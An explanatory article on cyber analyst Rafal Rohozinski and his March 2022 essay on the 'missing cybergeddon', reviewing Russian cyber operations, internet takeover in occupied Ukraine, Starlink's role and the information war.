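# Rafal Rohozinski on the digital and information front of the Russia–Ukraine war

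## Who is Rafal Rohozinski, and what has he published on the war?

Rafal Rohozinski is a Canadian analyst of cyber conflict and a co-founder of SecDev, a consultancy that advises governments, companies and international organisations on digital risks. Since the 2000s he has worked on internet censorship, online espionage and the military use of computer networks, with some of that work done in or about the former Soviet Union. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he published an essay on what the war could teach about future conflict.

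Several terms recur in accounts of the war's digital side. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or destroy an opponent's systems or data. Some use a wiper, malicious software that deletes data so that the infected computer stops working. Information warfare is the use of information, and of control over its channels, to weaken an opponent or sway an audience. It depends heavily on connectivity, meaning working access to telephone, internet and satellite networks, because nobody can persuade, warn or command people who are cut off. Open-source intelligence is drawn from material anyone can obtain, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images.

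### From field work to SecDev

Rohozinski came to the subject through work in conflict zones. According to *Rafal Rohozinski*, a profile from the French public college Cnam, he spent 17 years in operational roles in 37 countries, including war-torn parts of the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and Africa. According to SecDev's company history, he and his two co-founders worked for the United Nations and other bodies on issues such as small arms, conflict resolution and humanitarian response. The three say they saw first-hand how new means of communication changed the conflicts around them.

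By the mid-2000s he was directing the Advanced Network Research Group at the University of Cambridge. With a grant from the Ford Foundation, he launched two projects with the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Harvard's Berkman Centre. The OpenNet Initiative measured how states censor and control the internet, and MIT Press published its findings in three volumes. Rohozinski was one of the project's principal investigators and led its research teams in Eurasia. The Information Warfare Monitor, which SecDev and the Citizen Lab ran together, studied strategic rivalry between states in cyberspace.

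His censorship research led him to an argument about state power that bears on information warfare. He and Ronald Deibert of the Citizen Lab described a move towards "next generation" internet controls. The older method was filtering, in which internet providers block the sites on a government's list. According to Eurozine's *Rafal Rohozinski*, the two argued that authorities were shifting from heavy-handed filtering to combinations of subtler methods, and were trying to make this exercise of power seem normal. Writing about political struggle in Iran and elsewhere, they also warned against both overstating and underestimating how much technology could help opponents of the state.

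The Information Warfare Monitor's best-known work was its 2009 GhostNet investigation, which uncovered a cyber-espionage network. In such a network, spying software hidden on each victim's computer sends files to a server that the spies control, so an investigator who finds the server can often identify other victims. The GhostNet team included Rohozinski, Greg Walton, Arnav Manchanda and Nart Villeneuve, and worked with Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge. By SecDev's count, the team documented Chinese espionage against the Tibetan government in exile and another 130 targets around the world. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page.

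The claims that Rohozinski and his company now make for GhostNet need some care. In his first-person World Economic Forum profile, *Rafal Rohozinski*, he describes the network as the first state-sponsored one that anyone had documented. States had spied through computer networks long before 2009; in the 1980s the KGB paid West German hackers for material from American military computers. State sponsorship is also harder to show than infection. Investigators can learn from a server whose machines the software reached, but they need further evidence to establish who gave the orders. The same difficulty affects claims about who is behind cyber operations in Ukraine.

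Rohozinski founded SecDev in 2007 with Deirdre Collings and Robert Muggah, a specialist in security and development and his frequent co-author. The name combines "security" and "development", and the founders first imagined a "think-do tank" that would connect academics with practitioners. Commercial work grew quickly after GhostNet. In 2009 the company created an affiliate, SecDev Cyber, to sell its techniques for finding espionage networks. One product looked for malicious software through the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Spying software usually has to look up the address of the server it reports to, so an unusual request can reveal an infected machine. The affiliate became Zeropoint Security in 2017, and the World Bank's *Rafal Rohozinski* lists him as its chief executive. Zeropoint also built Blackwatch, a system for monitoring internet censorship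 that the BBC and other Western broadcasters have used in countries such as Syria, China and Iran.

Psiphon, which SecDev and the Citizen Lab co-founded, makes a circumvention tool, software that lets people reach websites their government blocks. Such tools generally send a user's traffic through a server abroad, so the local internet provider sees a connection to that server and not to the blocked site. Rohozinski ran both Psiphon and SecDev from 2009 to 2012, and SecDev credits him with making Psiphon profitable.

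The Small Wars Journal's undated biography, *Rafal Rohozinski*, places him in a working group of Americans, Russians and Chinese on the military use of cyberspace. The group was "track 1.5", meaning that officials met with outside experts without formally negotiating for their governments. He and Muggah have also written about Russia's competition with China, Europe and the United States in Central Asia. In *Disrupting digital harms in Central Asia*, they argue that a digital "Great Game" is under way there and that its outcome will affect the future of the internet well beyond the region.

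### What he sells, and to whom

Rohozinski works in the market he analyses. SecDev sells risk analysis and cyber security, and several of its customers have a direct interest in how people understand modern war. The company reports a partnership from 2009 with Palantir, an American firm that supplies data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services, and the governments of the United States, Britain and Canada to improve open-source intelligence on cyber threats. SecDev also built open-source intelligence tools for the US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps' information operations centre, and supplied the American and British defence ministries with intelligence products on Libya and the Sahel.

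SecDev says it has also worked for civilian clients, advising Facebook and TikTok on violent extremism and helping Canada's foreign ministry develop its digital diplomacy. It set up a data science and AI team after a reorganisation in 2017, and says that by 2021 it was combining open-source intelligence with generative AI. Rohozinski lists himself as a board member of the Canadian Association of Defence and Security Industries, the trade body for companies that sell to the country's armed forces and security agencies.

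These interests do not all favour the same conclusions. A company that sells cyber defence gains when customers fear cyber attacks, so an essay about a cyber catastrophe that failed to arrive does little to promote its business. Readers have more reason for caution where Rohozinski stresses the military value of public data, commercial technology or AI, since SecDev has sold such capabilities to armed forces. In those cases, it helps to have evidence from people without a commercial interest.

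His academic ties raise a milder version of the problem. Rohozinski was a principal investigator of the OpenNet Initiative, which measured censorship, while he ran a company whose product circumvented it. SecDev and Psiphon paid for student internships and fellowships at the Citizen Lab, where he was senior adviser between 2008 and 2012. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but they do mean that the Citizen Lab, SecDev and Psiphon are not three independent sources on the quality of his work. The most flattering accounts of it come from him or his company.

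### His writing on cyber war before the invasion

Rohozinski had been writing about cyber operations as an instrument of war for more than a decade when Russia invaded. He co-wrote "Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War", published in 2011 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Stuxnet was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. It showed that code alone could break machinery, but left open whether an army could use such code in the middle of a campaign. Stuxnet's makers had prepared an attack on one plant in secret and could wait for it to work, whereas an invading general needs many targets to fail on a particular day.

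A second *Survival* article, "The New Reality of Cyber War", followed. His speaker biography for the RSA Conference, a large security-industry meeting, lists it beside a study of how special operations forces could use cyber capabilities against terrorism. Cnam adds a 2011 work for the US Army War College on the strategic utility of cyberspace operations. SecDev had held three workshops with the same college on how the internet, social media and cyber operations would change conflict. Much of this work was therefore for soldiers who wanted to know what cyber operations could do for them.

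Until February 2019, Rohozinski was also a consulting senior fellow at the institute that produces *Survival*, in its programme on cyber, space and future conflict. He has since been a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute.

### The essay of March 2022

His essay on the war appeared on *Survival*'s blog on 9 March 2022, the fourteenth day of the invasion. Kavanagh's *Ukraine*, a reading list from the war studies department at King's College London, gives its title as "The Missing 'Cybergeddon'", with a subtitle about lessons for "the future of warfare". The essay's web address has the narrower phrase "future of cyber war". The difference matters because cyber attacks can fall short of expectations in a war that still changes how armies use networks and information.

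"Cybergeddon" meant a cyber assault on the scale of the military one, which many people had feared at the start of the invasion. As the title indicates, Rohozinski started from its absence. Many others had noticed it too. Kavanagh lists a *Washington Post* article of 28 February reporting that the dire predictions had not come true, at least not yet, and a *New York Times* column of 11 March headlined "The Ukrainian Cyberwar That Wasn't". The researchers Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadia Kostyuk had rejected the idea of cyber "shock and awe" more than two weeks before the invasion. The absence was still a puzzle in early May, when Russia Matters published *Why Hasn't Russia Unleashed 'Cybergeddon' in Its War on Ukraine?* (2022).

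The essay was published under Rohozinski's name alone, and its argument is his rather than SecDev's. SecDev mentions the war only in passing in its company history, where it describes its work as the information security officer for Canada's capital city during the pandemic and "the onset of Russia's conflict with Ukraine". It also reports taking on more work in cyber defence and critical infrastructure protection in 2022. That year, Muggah was leading a new SecDev practice on cities, climate change and the green transition.

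The date limits what the essay could take into account. By 9 March, security researchers had already reported several wipers in Ukraine, and the French newspaper *Libération* had covered suspicions that sabotage caused the failure of the KA-SAT satellite network. But the security company ESET did not report another wiper, CaddyWiper, until 15 March, and a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky was in the news on 17 March. On 18 March the scholar Thomas Rid challenged the talk of a missing cyber war in a *New York Times* article headlined "Why You Haven't Heard About the Secret Cyberwar in Ukraine".

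## Did cyber attacks matter as much as expected?

On 9 March 2022, Rohozinski wrote that the expected cyber war had "yet to materialize" but the cyber front was not quiet. The passages Russia Matters reprinted focus more on software that Western companies might withhold from Russia than on hacking.

### Rohozinski's two predictions

Rohozinski first argued that sanctions could damage Russia's ability to fight. Oracle and SAP had suspended operations in Russia, where banks, telecommunications operators and government bodies relied on their software. If the companies revoked the software licences, he reasoned, most databases would stop working. Russia's armed forces and arms industry might then lack the digital tools to build, field or use weapons, and the whole economy could fall back into "a pre-information-technology age".

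He also expected Russia to become more active, because he saw signs that it was "belatedly waking up" to the cyber front. Pro-government disinformation had grown in recent days, and a decree had ordered Russian websites to remove scripts that exposed them to attack and to switch to domestic domain-name servers. He thought these defences might signal "a more dangerous phase of the cyber war", which makes sense if a government secures its own networks before launching attacks that invite retaliation. The word "belatedly" also suggests that Moscow had neglected the cyber front, which could explain the quiet opening.

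The sanctions forecast went too far. An organisation that loses its software licence loses updates and support, but a database on its own servers usually keeps running. Russia kept producing missiles and drones, and its hackers remained active. A more modest version of the claim has some support. Viktor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, argued in RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front?* that sanctions and the emigration of technology workers had limited Russian cyber operations. *The cybersecurity dimension of the war in Ukraine* (Barichella, 2025) also lists both factors.

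It is hard to say how much difference the technology sanctions made. A Ukrainian official suggested in the New Statesman that they might have caused a fall in cyber attacks in early 2023. But the fall was in attacks by pro-Russian volunteer hackers, who have little need for Oracle's business software. Ukrainian officials also had a reason to tell Western audiences that sanctions worked.

The decree was weak evidence of a coming offensive. Kavanagh lists a *Vice* report of 8 March that interpreted it instead as preparation for cutting Russia off from the global internet. Russia also had an immediate reason to protect its websites. Ukraine had launched a volunteer "IT Army" at the end of February, and by mid-March *The Guardian* was reporting 300,000 volunteer hackers. A survey later found that more of the stolen passwords and other sensitive data on the open web in March came from Russia than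 from any other country.

### The attack on Viasat

By the time Rohozinski wrote, Russia had carried out its most visible cyber operation of the war. The American company Viasat sold broadband in Ukraine and much of Europe through the KA-SAT satellite, and the Ukrainian military used the service. Early on 24 February 2022, as the invasion began, attackers entered the part of the network used to manage customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The modems could no longer connect to the satellite, though the satellite was unharmed.

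Viasat reported that thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. A German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

The timing suggests that Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian command while its troops crossed the border. Whether it succeeded is still in dispute, and Zhora's statements support both views. In March 2022 he described a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war. That September he said the military had relied mainly on land lines and kept the satellite modems as a backup. Erica Lonergan and three co-authors had already pointed out in early March that the Ukrainian army used old-fashioned wired communications.

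Other networks also kept working. According to the Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, cameras at Ukrainian border posts kept sending pictures over the internet as Russian armoured columns drove past. Starlink terminals later replaced some of the lost capacity. The attack clearly worked against the modems, but its effect on the battle depends on how many units needed them in the first hours, which the Ukrainian military has good reason not to publish.

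### The wiper attacks

Russia's other destructive operations mostly used wipers. WhisperGate, which researchers found in January 2022, corrupted the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer reads to start. HermeticWiper erased data hours before the invasion. Kotenko, in *Beyond the Front Line*, describes server crashes at banks, ministries and media outlets in those weeks. The journalist Kim Zetter reported at the time that a wiper had also struck systems in two neighbouring countries. On 1 March ESET also described IsaacWiper and a worm, HermeticWizard, which spread from machine to machine by itself.

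By 27 April Microsoft had observed nearly 40 destructive attacks on hundreds of systems. More than 40 per cent of the attacks targeted organisations in critical infrastructure. The company thought it was probably seeing only a fraction of the activity.

EuRepoC's *One Year of Hostilities in Ukraine* describes very intense attacks in the first month, mostly with wipers and against targets such as government bodies and telecommunications companies, followed by less intense operations. It also cites a finding by Google and Mandiant that Ukraine suffered more disruptive operations in the first four months than in the previous eight years, so the decline was from an extraordinary peak.

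Part of the reason is how wipers work. An attacker needs access to a network before erasing anything on it, and getting in may take months. Once the wiper runs, the victim notices, rebuilds the machines and looks for the way in, so each attack tends to use up the access it relied on. Keir Giles, writing for Chatham House, reports Google's conclusion that Russia wasted access this way because it expected a short war and had not planned to keep some in reserve. Zhora added that Russia had lost some important access even before the invasion, and that gaining new access took time.

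In April, attackers nearly caused the harm Rohozinski had predicted. They broke into a Ukrainian energy company and tried to shut off power, but the defenders stopped them. Two million people could have lost electricity, according to Geers (2022) in *Computer Hacks in the Russia-Ukraine War*. Still, the wiper campaign as a whole was near its peak when Rohozinski was writing, and no worse phase followed.

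### Why did the attacks achieve so little?

Bateman (2022) gives the most direct assessment of military effect in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, and found that the operations apparently had little. He judged them by whether they helped Russia fight, so a wiper that ruined a ministry's computers counted for little unless it affected the war. He attributed the result to Russia's own limitations, the work of Ukraine and its partners, the circumstances of this war, and the nature of cyber operations. He judged that Russia could keep up the tempo it needed for only a matter of weeks.

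Poor planning is the explanation that best fits Rohozinski's word "belatedly". Marina Krotofil, a security researcher, told Tech Monitor that Russia would have had to start preparing a year ahead, but Putin gave his inner circle only about two months' notice of the invasion. She suspected that Russian hackers had already broken into Viasat, making it one of the few systems they could sabotage in time. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cyber security agency, thought the Kremlin might have kept its cyber staff out of the planning.

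Microsoft's evidence complicates this account, because the company saw Russian groups working their way into Ukrainian systems from March 2021, almost a year before the invasion. However, access gained for spying may not suit sabotage, because disabling an air-defence network at a chosen hour requires detailed knowledge of that network, while one working account is enough to read a ministry's email. Russia may have prepared widely, but not for the attacks its generals would have found useful.

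Some analysts suspected that Russia was deliberately holding back. It may have wanted to capture Ukrainian infrastructure intact, and Krebs noted that Russian troops were using Ukrainian telephone networks. This could explain why mobile service survived where Russian units needed it, but it is hard to reconcile with the wipers that hit telecommunications companies or the attack on Viasat.

Ukraine's defence was also stronger than in 2015, when Russian hackers cut power to part of the country. Barichella calls Ukrainian resilience a decisive factor and stresses the equipment, training and real-time help from Western agencies and companies. The United States and Britain sent defensive teams in December 2021. Chatham House notes that embedded foreign specialists left abruptly before the invasion, but cooperation seemed to recover quickly. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command,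 confirmed that American forces had conducted offensive, defensive and information operations, but did not say what the offensive ones were.

This defence is easy to overrate. According to Hartwell and Branea (2024), Ukraine's security service thwarted more than 4,500 major attacks in 2023, but that figure does not measure how much damage each attack would have done. Daniel Black, in IISS's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), warned against triumphalism because foreign governments and companies had improvised much of the help and left important gaps. Stephanie Carvin, in Carleton University's *Is Ukraine the Cyberwar That Wasn't?* (2022), doubted that defence alone could explain the lack of major attacks.

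A more general explanation is that cyber operations are poor weapons even when skilled hackers carry them out. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty, in *Goodbye Cyberwar*, find them "too slow, too weak, or too volatile" for an army to attack with. Maschmeyer had explained why in 2021. A hacker has to exploit weaknesses in somebody else's system without getting caught, which creates a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Working faster leaves less time to learn the system, so the attack is likely to do less damage or have unintended effects. A more damaging attack takes longer to prepare and is more likely to be discovered.

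The Viasat attack fits the argument reasonably well. It did considerable damage, but it probably relied on earlier access, and much of the disruption fell on customers outside Ukraine. It is also simpler for Russia to shell a power substation than to hack it, as Lonergan and her co-authors wrote. In September 2026 Russian drones hit two data centres in Kyiv, causing widespread internet outages, according to Team 4 Ukraine's *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, září 2026* (2026). A state that has no such weapons within range of its targets, or that wants to hide its part in an attack, may still prefer hacking.

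The later years of the war provide a rough test of these explanations. If bad planning in early 2022 had been the main obstacle, Russian cyber operations should have become much more useful to the army once Russia had years to prepare. But the best-known later attacks have been isolated and have had little visible effect at the front. This weakens the planning explanation, at least for the war as a whole. It does not separate the effect of the limits of cyber operations from that of Ukraine's strong defence, since the defenders were learning during the same years.

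### The case for a full-scale cyberwar

Others dispute that cyber attacks failed. Kirichenko (2025), in *Lessons From the World's First Full-Scale Cyberwar*, describes them as a core part of battlefield operations, synchronised with physical strikes. In the Atlantic Council's *Russia's cyberwar against Ukraine offers vital lessons for the West* (January 2023), Yurii Shchyhol, then head of Ukraine's communications security service, similarly argued that cyber attacks had become inseparable from the rest of Russia's aggression. He dated the start of Russia's assault to 14 January 2022, when a cyber attack targeted more than 20 government institutions.

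Black and David Cattler, both then at NATO, wrote in April 2022 that Russia used more destructive malware on the day of the invasion than the rest of the world's cyber powers combined typically use in a year. Their claim is about effort, so it is compatible with Bateman's finding about results.

Evidence that cyber attacks were coordinated with the army would matter more. Microsoft's best example is from 1 March 2022, when Russia announced that it would strike "disinformation" targets, fired a missile at a television tower in Kyiv and launched cyber attacks against a major broadcaster. The shared target makes coincidence unlikely. In other cases Microsoft often relied on timing, which is weaker evidence in a month when both missiles and cyber attacks arrived almost daily. In April 2022, Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke concluded that, as far as they could tell, Russia had not yet made cyber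 operations an integral part of its military campaign.

The published counts do not settle the matter, because they measure different things:

- Dubov (2022), in *The War in Cyberspace*, compares attacks on Ukraine's information infrastructure in the first month of the war with the same period a year earlier, and finds three times as many.
- Microsoft counted more than 237 operations by at least six Russia-aligned groups by late April 2022, including espionage.
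- CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* analyses operations that investigators have attributed to Russia, which leaves out any whose authors remain unknown.
- Ukraine's computer emergency response team processed 549 incidents and attacks between January and April 2023.

None of these totals measures military effect. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) collected verdicts on the cyber side of the war, including "game changer" and "relentless and destructive". Carvin argued that people who expect a cyberwar to ruin infrastructure see no such damage in Ukraine, while people who think of cyber operations as a covert tool see plenty of those operations. She thought the two camps agreed on more than they admitted.

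### Espionage and sabotage since 2023

Russia has kept the ability to do serious damage. *December pattern in Eastern European cyber effect operations* (j91321, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous security blogger, lists three operations linked to the Russian state: an attempt to destroy the infrastructure of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023; the disruption of the justice ministry's registers on 19 December 2024; and an attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. The blogger suggests that December 2022 may have had no comparable attack because Russia had used so many operations around the invasion and new ones take a long time to prepare.

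The cyber attack on Kyivstar cut off service to about 24 million subscribers, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said that the hackers had been in the company's systems since at least May, and that the attack had no great effect on the armed forces, which did not depend on the civilian network. Civilians were affected much more. Their losses also matter in a war of attrition, so judging the attack only by its effect on the battlefield understates what Russia gained.

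The volume of attacks is still high. *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Microsoft ranks Ukraine third in the world and first in Europe for cyber attacks. Malware accounted for 33 per cent of incidents in the first half of 2026 and system compromises for 4.5 per cent. *Cyber Threat Landscape of the Russia Ukraine War* (Beyeler and Chaugny, 2026) recorded about 1,650 claimed attacks on Ukrainian organisations between January 2025 and January 2026, and fewer than 600 on Russian ones. Floods of traffic meant to make online services unavailable drove the Ukrainian total. These attacks are easy to launch and boast about, so the totals are a poor measure of serious damage. *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (Ilves and Rogers, 2026) reports that Russian attacks using AI are spreading.

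Espionage rarely appears in such lists because successful spying leaves the hacked system running. EuRepoC found that Russia and its proxies concentrated on spying and disinformation, and Bateman regarded spying as the greatest continuing cyber risk to Ukraine. Stolen plans or locations could help Russia aim its missiles without anyone tracing a strike back to a hacked account. Public evidence therefore probably understates the importance of espionage more than that of wipers.

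The same hidden access can later be used for sabotage. Lauren Sukin told LSE EUROPP (2025), a blog of the London School of Economics, that the United States, Russia and China have all found weaknesses in their adversaries' key infrastructure that they could exploit in a war. Possible targets include electricity grids, dams and military command systems. In March 2025 Serhii Demediuk, a senior Ukrainian security official, said in The Record's *Ukraine seeks to bolster offensive cyber capabilities amid rising threats from Russia* that his country could not defend itself forever and was strengthening its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

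### Which lessons may not carry over

Russia's results in Ukraine are an uncertain guide to what it could do elsewhere. In the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025), Justin Sherman advises governments to distinguish Russia's capabilities from how well it used them in the war. A rushed plan can waste a strong capability, and a country that has not spent eight years under Russian attack may be easier to hurt.

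Other attackers may also have different goals from Russia's. Russia set out to occupy Ukraine, and its troops could use bombs and artillery at close range. Carvin suggests that destructive cyber operations may appeal more to a state that wants to strike from a distance without taking territory. Black thought the lessons for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were murky. Western specialists and equipment could reach Ukraine overland through friendly countries, whereas Taiwan is an island that China might blockade.

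Ariel Levite, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), cautioned that all such conclusions rest on imperfect knowledge of one unfinished war, and that current and future adversaries are also learning from it. For example, an attacker who has studied Russia's first month in Ukraine might save some of its access to enemy networks for the second month of a war.

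## How have networks, public information and AI changed the fighting?

Rohozinski counted software licences, website servers and disinformation as part of the cyber front, along with hacking. Each is a way to control what an enemy can use, see or say. Russia has done this most completely in the parts of Ukraine it occupies.

### How Russia took over the internet in occupied areas

A small internet provider pays a larger network to carry its customers' traffic to and from the rest of the internet, and its routers announce to neighbouring networks which path leads to its addresses. Anyone who can make the provider change its carrier can therefore route a whole town's traffic through another country without changing anything on the residents' computers.

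Kherson, a southern city that Russian troops captured in March 2022, lost its internet connections on 30 April. When service returned the next day, a local provider was sending its traffic through Miranda Media, a Crimean company with ties to the Russian state operator Rostelecom. The provider went back to Ukrainian carriers within days, but at the end of May it returned to the Russian route, and other providers moved to it as well. Traffic from Kherson then ran to Crimea, through a cable under the Kerch Strait and into Russia. Outsiders could watch this happen because networks announce their routes publicly. Analysts have used network measurements to follow connectivity through the war, as Madory does in *Ukraine’s Wartime Internet from the Inside*.

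Once the traffic passed through Russia, Russian rules applied to it. Operators there must block the sites on the state's list, which by then included Facebook, Instagram and many independent news outlets, and give the security service, the FSB, direct access to their networks. Encryption hides the content of most web pages and messages, but an operator can still see which services a customer connects to, when and for how long. Mobile phones reveal more, because they can link a person's name to a location. When Ukrainian mobile service in Kherson stopped, residents who wanted a working phone had to buy a Russian SIM card and show a passport.

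The takeover needed little hacking because soldiers controlled the buildings, the cables and the staff, so they could use coercion instead of stealth. In *Russia’s Networked Authoritarianism in Ukraine’s Occupied Territories during the Full-Scale Invasion*, Lokot argues that the Kremlin has carried its domestic methods of censorship and surveillance across the border as part of its arsenal. She wants scholars of cyber warfare to pay more attention to these methods.

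The case only partly fits Rohozinski's pre-war work on internet controls, in which he and Deibert expected states to move from crude blocking towards subtler methods that seem normal. Passport checks for SIM cards fit that prediction. So does moving a provider to a different carrier, since residents might notice only that some pages no longer opened. But the occupier also used crude methods, cutting off a city and then blocking its main sources of news, perhaps because it was in a hurry.

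Castro, in *Russia's quest to seize control of the internet in Ukraine*, lists some ways residents can get round the controls: virtual private networks (VPNs), the Tor browser, roaming SIM cards and Bluetooth networks that pass messages directly between nearby phones. VPNs and Tor need a connection to the outside world, so neither helps in a complete shutdown. A dishonest VPN provider can also spy on its users, and Ukrainian officials advised people to choose only reputable providers.

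Demand for such tools inside Russia grew quickly. Psiphon, the circumvention company that SecDev co-founded, had about 48,000 Russian users a day before the invasion and more than a million by mid-March 2022, one of its advisers told The Moscow Times (2022). By July the average was nearly 1.5 million. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many people used the tool to read about the war and how many only wanted to use Instagram again.

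### Who keeps Ukraine online?

In the rest of Ukraine the internet was disrupted but mostly kept working. Traffic in the Kharkiv and Chernihiv regions fell by 60 per cent in the first days of the war, according to Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. It rose by 50 per cent in Rivne and 28 per cent in Lviv, both in the west. These changes partly reflect the movement of refugees, who took their phones with them.

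Internet providers lost service because of both cable damage and cyber attacks. UADOM's *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine*, a set of slides from a Ukrainian domain-name conference, records an outage from a severed fibre cable on 25 February 2022 and another from a cyber attack on 9 March. On 28 March a cyber attack hit Ukrtelecom, the former state monopoly, which gradually lost connectivity over about five hours. Ukrtelecom was the seventh most popular destination for traffic, but it was the only provider in many villages.

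Ukraine has many providers, so no single failure cuts off the whole country. But this protects it less than the number of companies suggests, because separate companies can depend on equipment in the same buildings. Team 4 Ukraine reported that the September 2026 drone strikes on two Kyiv data centres left customers of at least four such providers without reliable service.

Satellites avoid that weakness. A Starlink terminal, a dish small enough to carry in a backpack, sends data to a satellite in low orbit, which passes it to a ground station that may be in another country. The user needs electricity but no local cable or telephone mast. CircleID's *Starlink in Ukraine* recounts that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk for the service in a public post on 26 February 2022. Musk replied the same day that it was active. Soldiers soon used it to send drone video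 to artillery crews and commanders.

Other companies helped just as quickly. A week before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could leave the country. Amazon and Microsoft then helped to copy registers to servers abroad, where wiper malware and missiles could not reach them. Schroeder (2025), in *Building the digital front line*, calls the technology companies' support essential and often irreplaceable, and finds that they gave it largely on their own initiative in the early months.

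A company that volunteers communications services in a war can also limit them, which lets a businessman decide who can communicate. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack with naval drones. The next month he said that SpaceX, which runs Starlink, could not pay for the service indefinitely. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Chatham House (2024) describes a similar episode in Gaza, where Musk announced during an Israeli communications blackout that Starlink would connect internationally recognised aid organisations.

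Companies have reason to hesitate before supporting one side, because doing so may expose them to the legal consequences of being a party to the conflict, as Chatham House points out, and commitments can last longer and cost more than planned. Chatham House also thinks that a company would damage its reputation by withdrawing critical help during a war. That gives Ukraine some protection against a complete withdrawal, but less against quiet restrictions on where or how a service works. Contracts are a firmer safeguard, although a government that pays for a service can also change its mind. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in 2023, and Poland pays for many of the terminals.

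Russian troops lost access to Starlink in February 2026. They had been using thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals to control drones and to link front-line units with headquarters. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX disabled these by allowing only terminals on an approved list to connect. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that this severely disrupted Russian command and control. In an interview republished by Newswav, Andriy Biletsky, a Ukrainian corps commander, said the Russians would not recover the same efficiency in the foreseeable future, but that the two armies would be level again if Ukraine also lost Starlink.

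This is the closest the war has come to Rohozinski's 2022 prediction that Western companies could deprive Russia's army of the digital tools it needed to fight. He had the wrong product in mind, because a database can still be used after its licence ends, while a satellite terminal is useless as soon as the operator refuses its signal. Armies are more exposed to suppliers of services than to suppliers of goods, and they now buy many more services. The Carnegie Endowment observes that private firms in some cases dominate the digital infrastructure that armed forces rely on.

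The size of the effect is less certain. At about the same time, the Kremlin restricted Russian soldiers' access to Telegram, a messaging app many units used to coordinate, so Starlink's share of the disruption is hard to isolate. Biletsky also had an incentive to exaggerate Russia's difficulties.

### The contest over what people believe

Rohozinski wrote that Russian information warfare had been "more present and robust in recent days" after a slow start. In a fuller study, *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (2023), Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, also describes a slow start. He found that Ukraine's resilience to Russian information campaigns contradicted the assumptions of Moscow and many foreign observers. He also reports a broad consensus that Russia's cyber forces were unprepared for the kind of war that followed.

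Rohozinski wrote about the volume of messages with only two weeks of evidence, while Giles had well over a year of evidence and could ask whether such campaigns worked. More messages don't necessarily bring more influence, and Ukrainians under bombardment were unlikely to believe that Russia had come to liberate them.

Rohozinski's choice of examples holds up better than his sense of where things were heading. He discussed disinformation in the same passage as the order that Russian websites use domestic domain-name servers. Russian military thinkers likewise treat networks and minds as parts of a single "information confrontation". The server order affects both, because moving these lookups to Russia protects websites from foreign interference and also brings them within reach of Russian censors. In Kherson, the carrier that restored the internet also decided which news people could read.

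Abroad, each side did best with a different audience. In September 2022 the Baker Institute observed that Ukrainian propaganda reached Western audiences widely, while Russia directed its own at Russians and the Global South. The Toda Peace Institute credits Ukraine with shifting international opinion through open-source data, digital allies and skilful campaigns, after eight years in which Russia had largely shaped how outsiders saw the fighting in Donbas. But Western opinion would probably have moved a long way even with mediocre Ukrainian campaigns, because a full-scale invasion is much harder to explain away than a murky proxy war.

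Ukraine's success depended on people believing it, and AI has both helped Ukraine and put that trust at risk. The fake video of Zelensky in March 2022 did little harm, since the real president was appearing in public every day. One of Ukraine's own mistakes was arguably worse. After a Russian missile killed 44 people in Dnipro, the Ukrainian parliament's Twitter account illustrated the news with an AI-generated picture, even though photographs of the attack existed. The Global Governance Institute's *How Ukraine uses AI to fight Russian information operations* criticises the post because users shared the picture as if it showed the scene, and because Russian propagandists could exploit it.

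Ukrainian officials expect the information war to continue after the fighting ends. Andrii Yusov, an intelligence official, told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, that Russia would move resources into propaganda against NATO and the European Union once combat declined. His prediction is plausible, but it also supports the case for continued Western support.

### From a phone to a target, or to a courtroom

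Civilians have supplied much of the war's information. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital ministry launched eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a chatbot for reporting Russian troops. Users log in through Diia, the state app that holds Ukrainians' identity documents, which makes it harder for Russians to send false reports. They then send a place, a time, a description and perhaps a photograph. Analysts compare each report with others and with drone or satellite pictures. If they confirm it, they can pass the position to a unit, whose commander decides whether to fire.

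A second app, ePPO, is simpler. Someone who sees or hears a drone or missile points their phone at it and presses a button, and the app sends the phone's position and the direction it is facing. Reports from several places give air defenders the target's approximate course, which helps against low-flying weapons that radar may miss.

People can reveal a military position without meaning to. In August 2022 a pro-Russian journalist posted photographs from a base of the Wagner mercenary group in occupied Popasna, and one showed a street sign with the address. Ukrainian forces struck the building within days. Such posts can also expose Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine had already made it a crime to publish their positions without permission.

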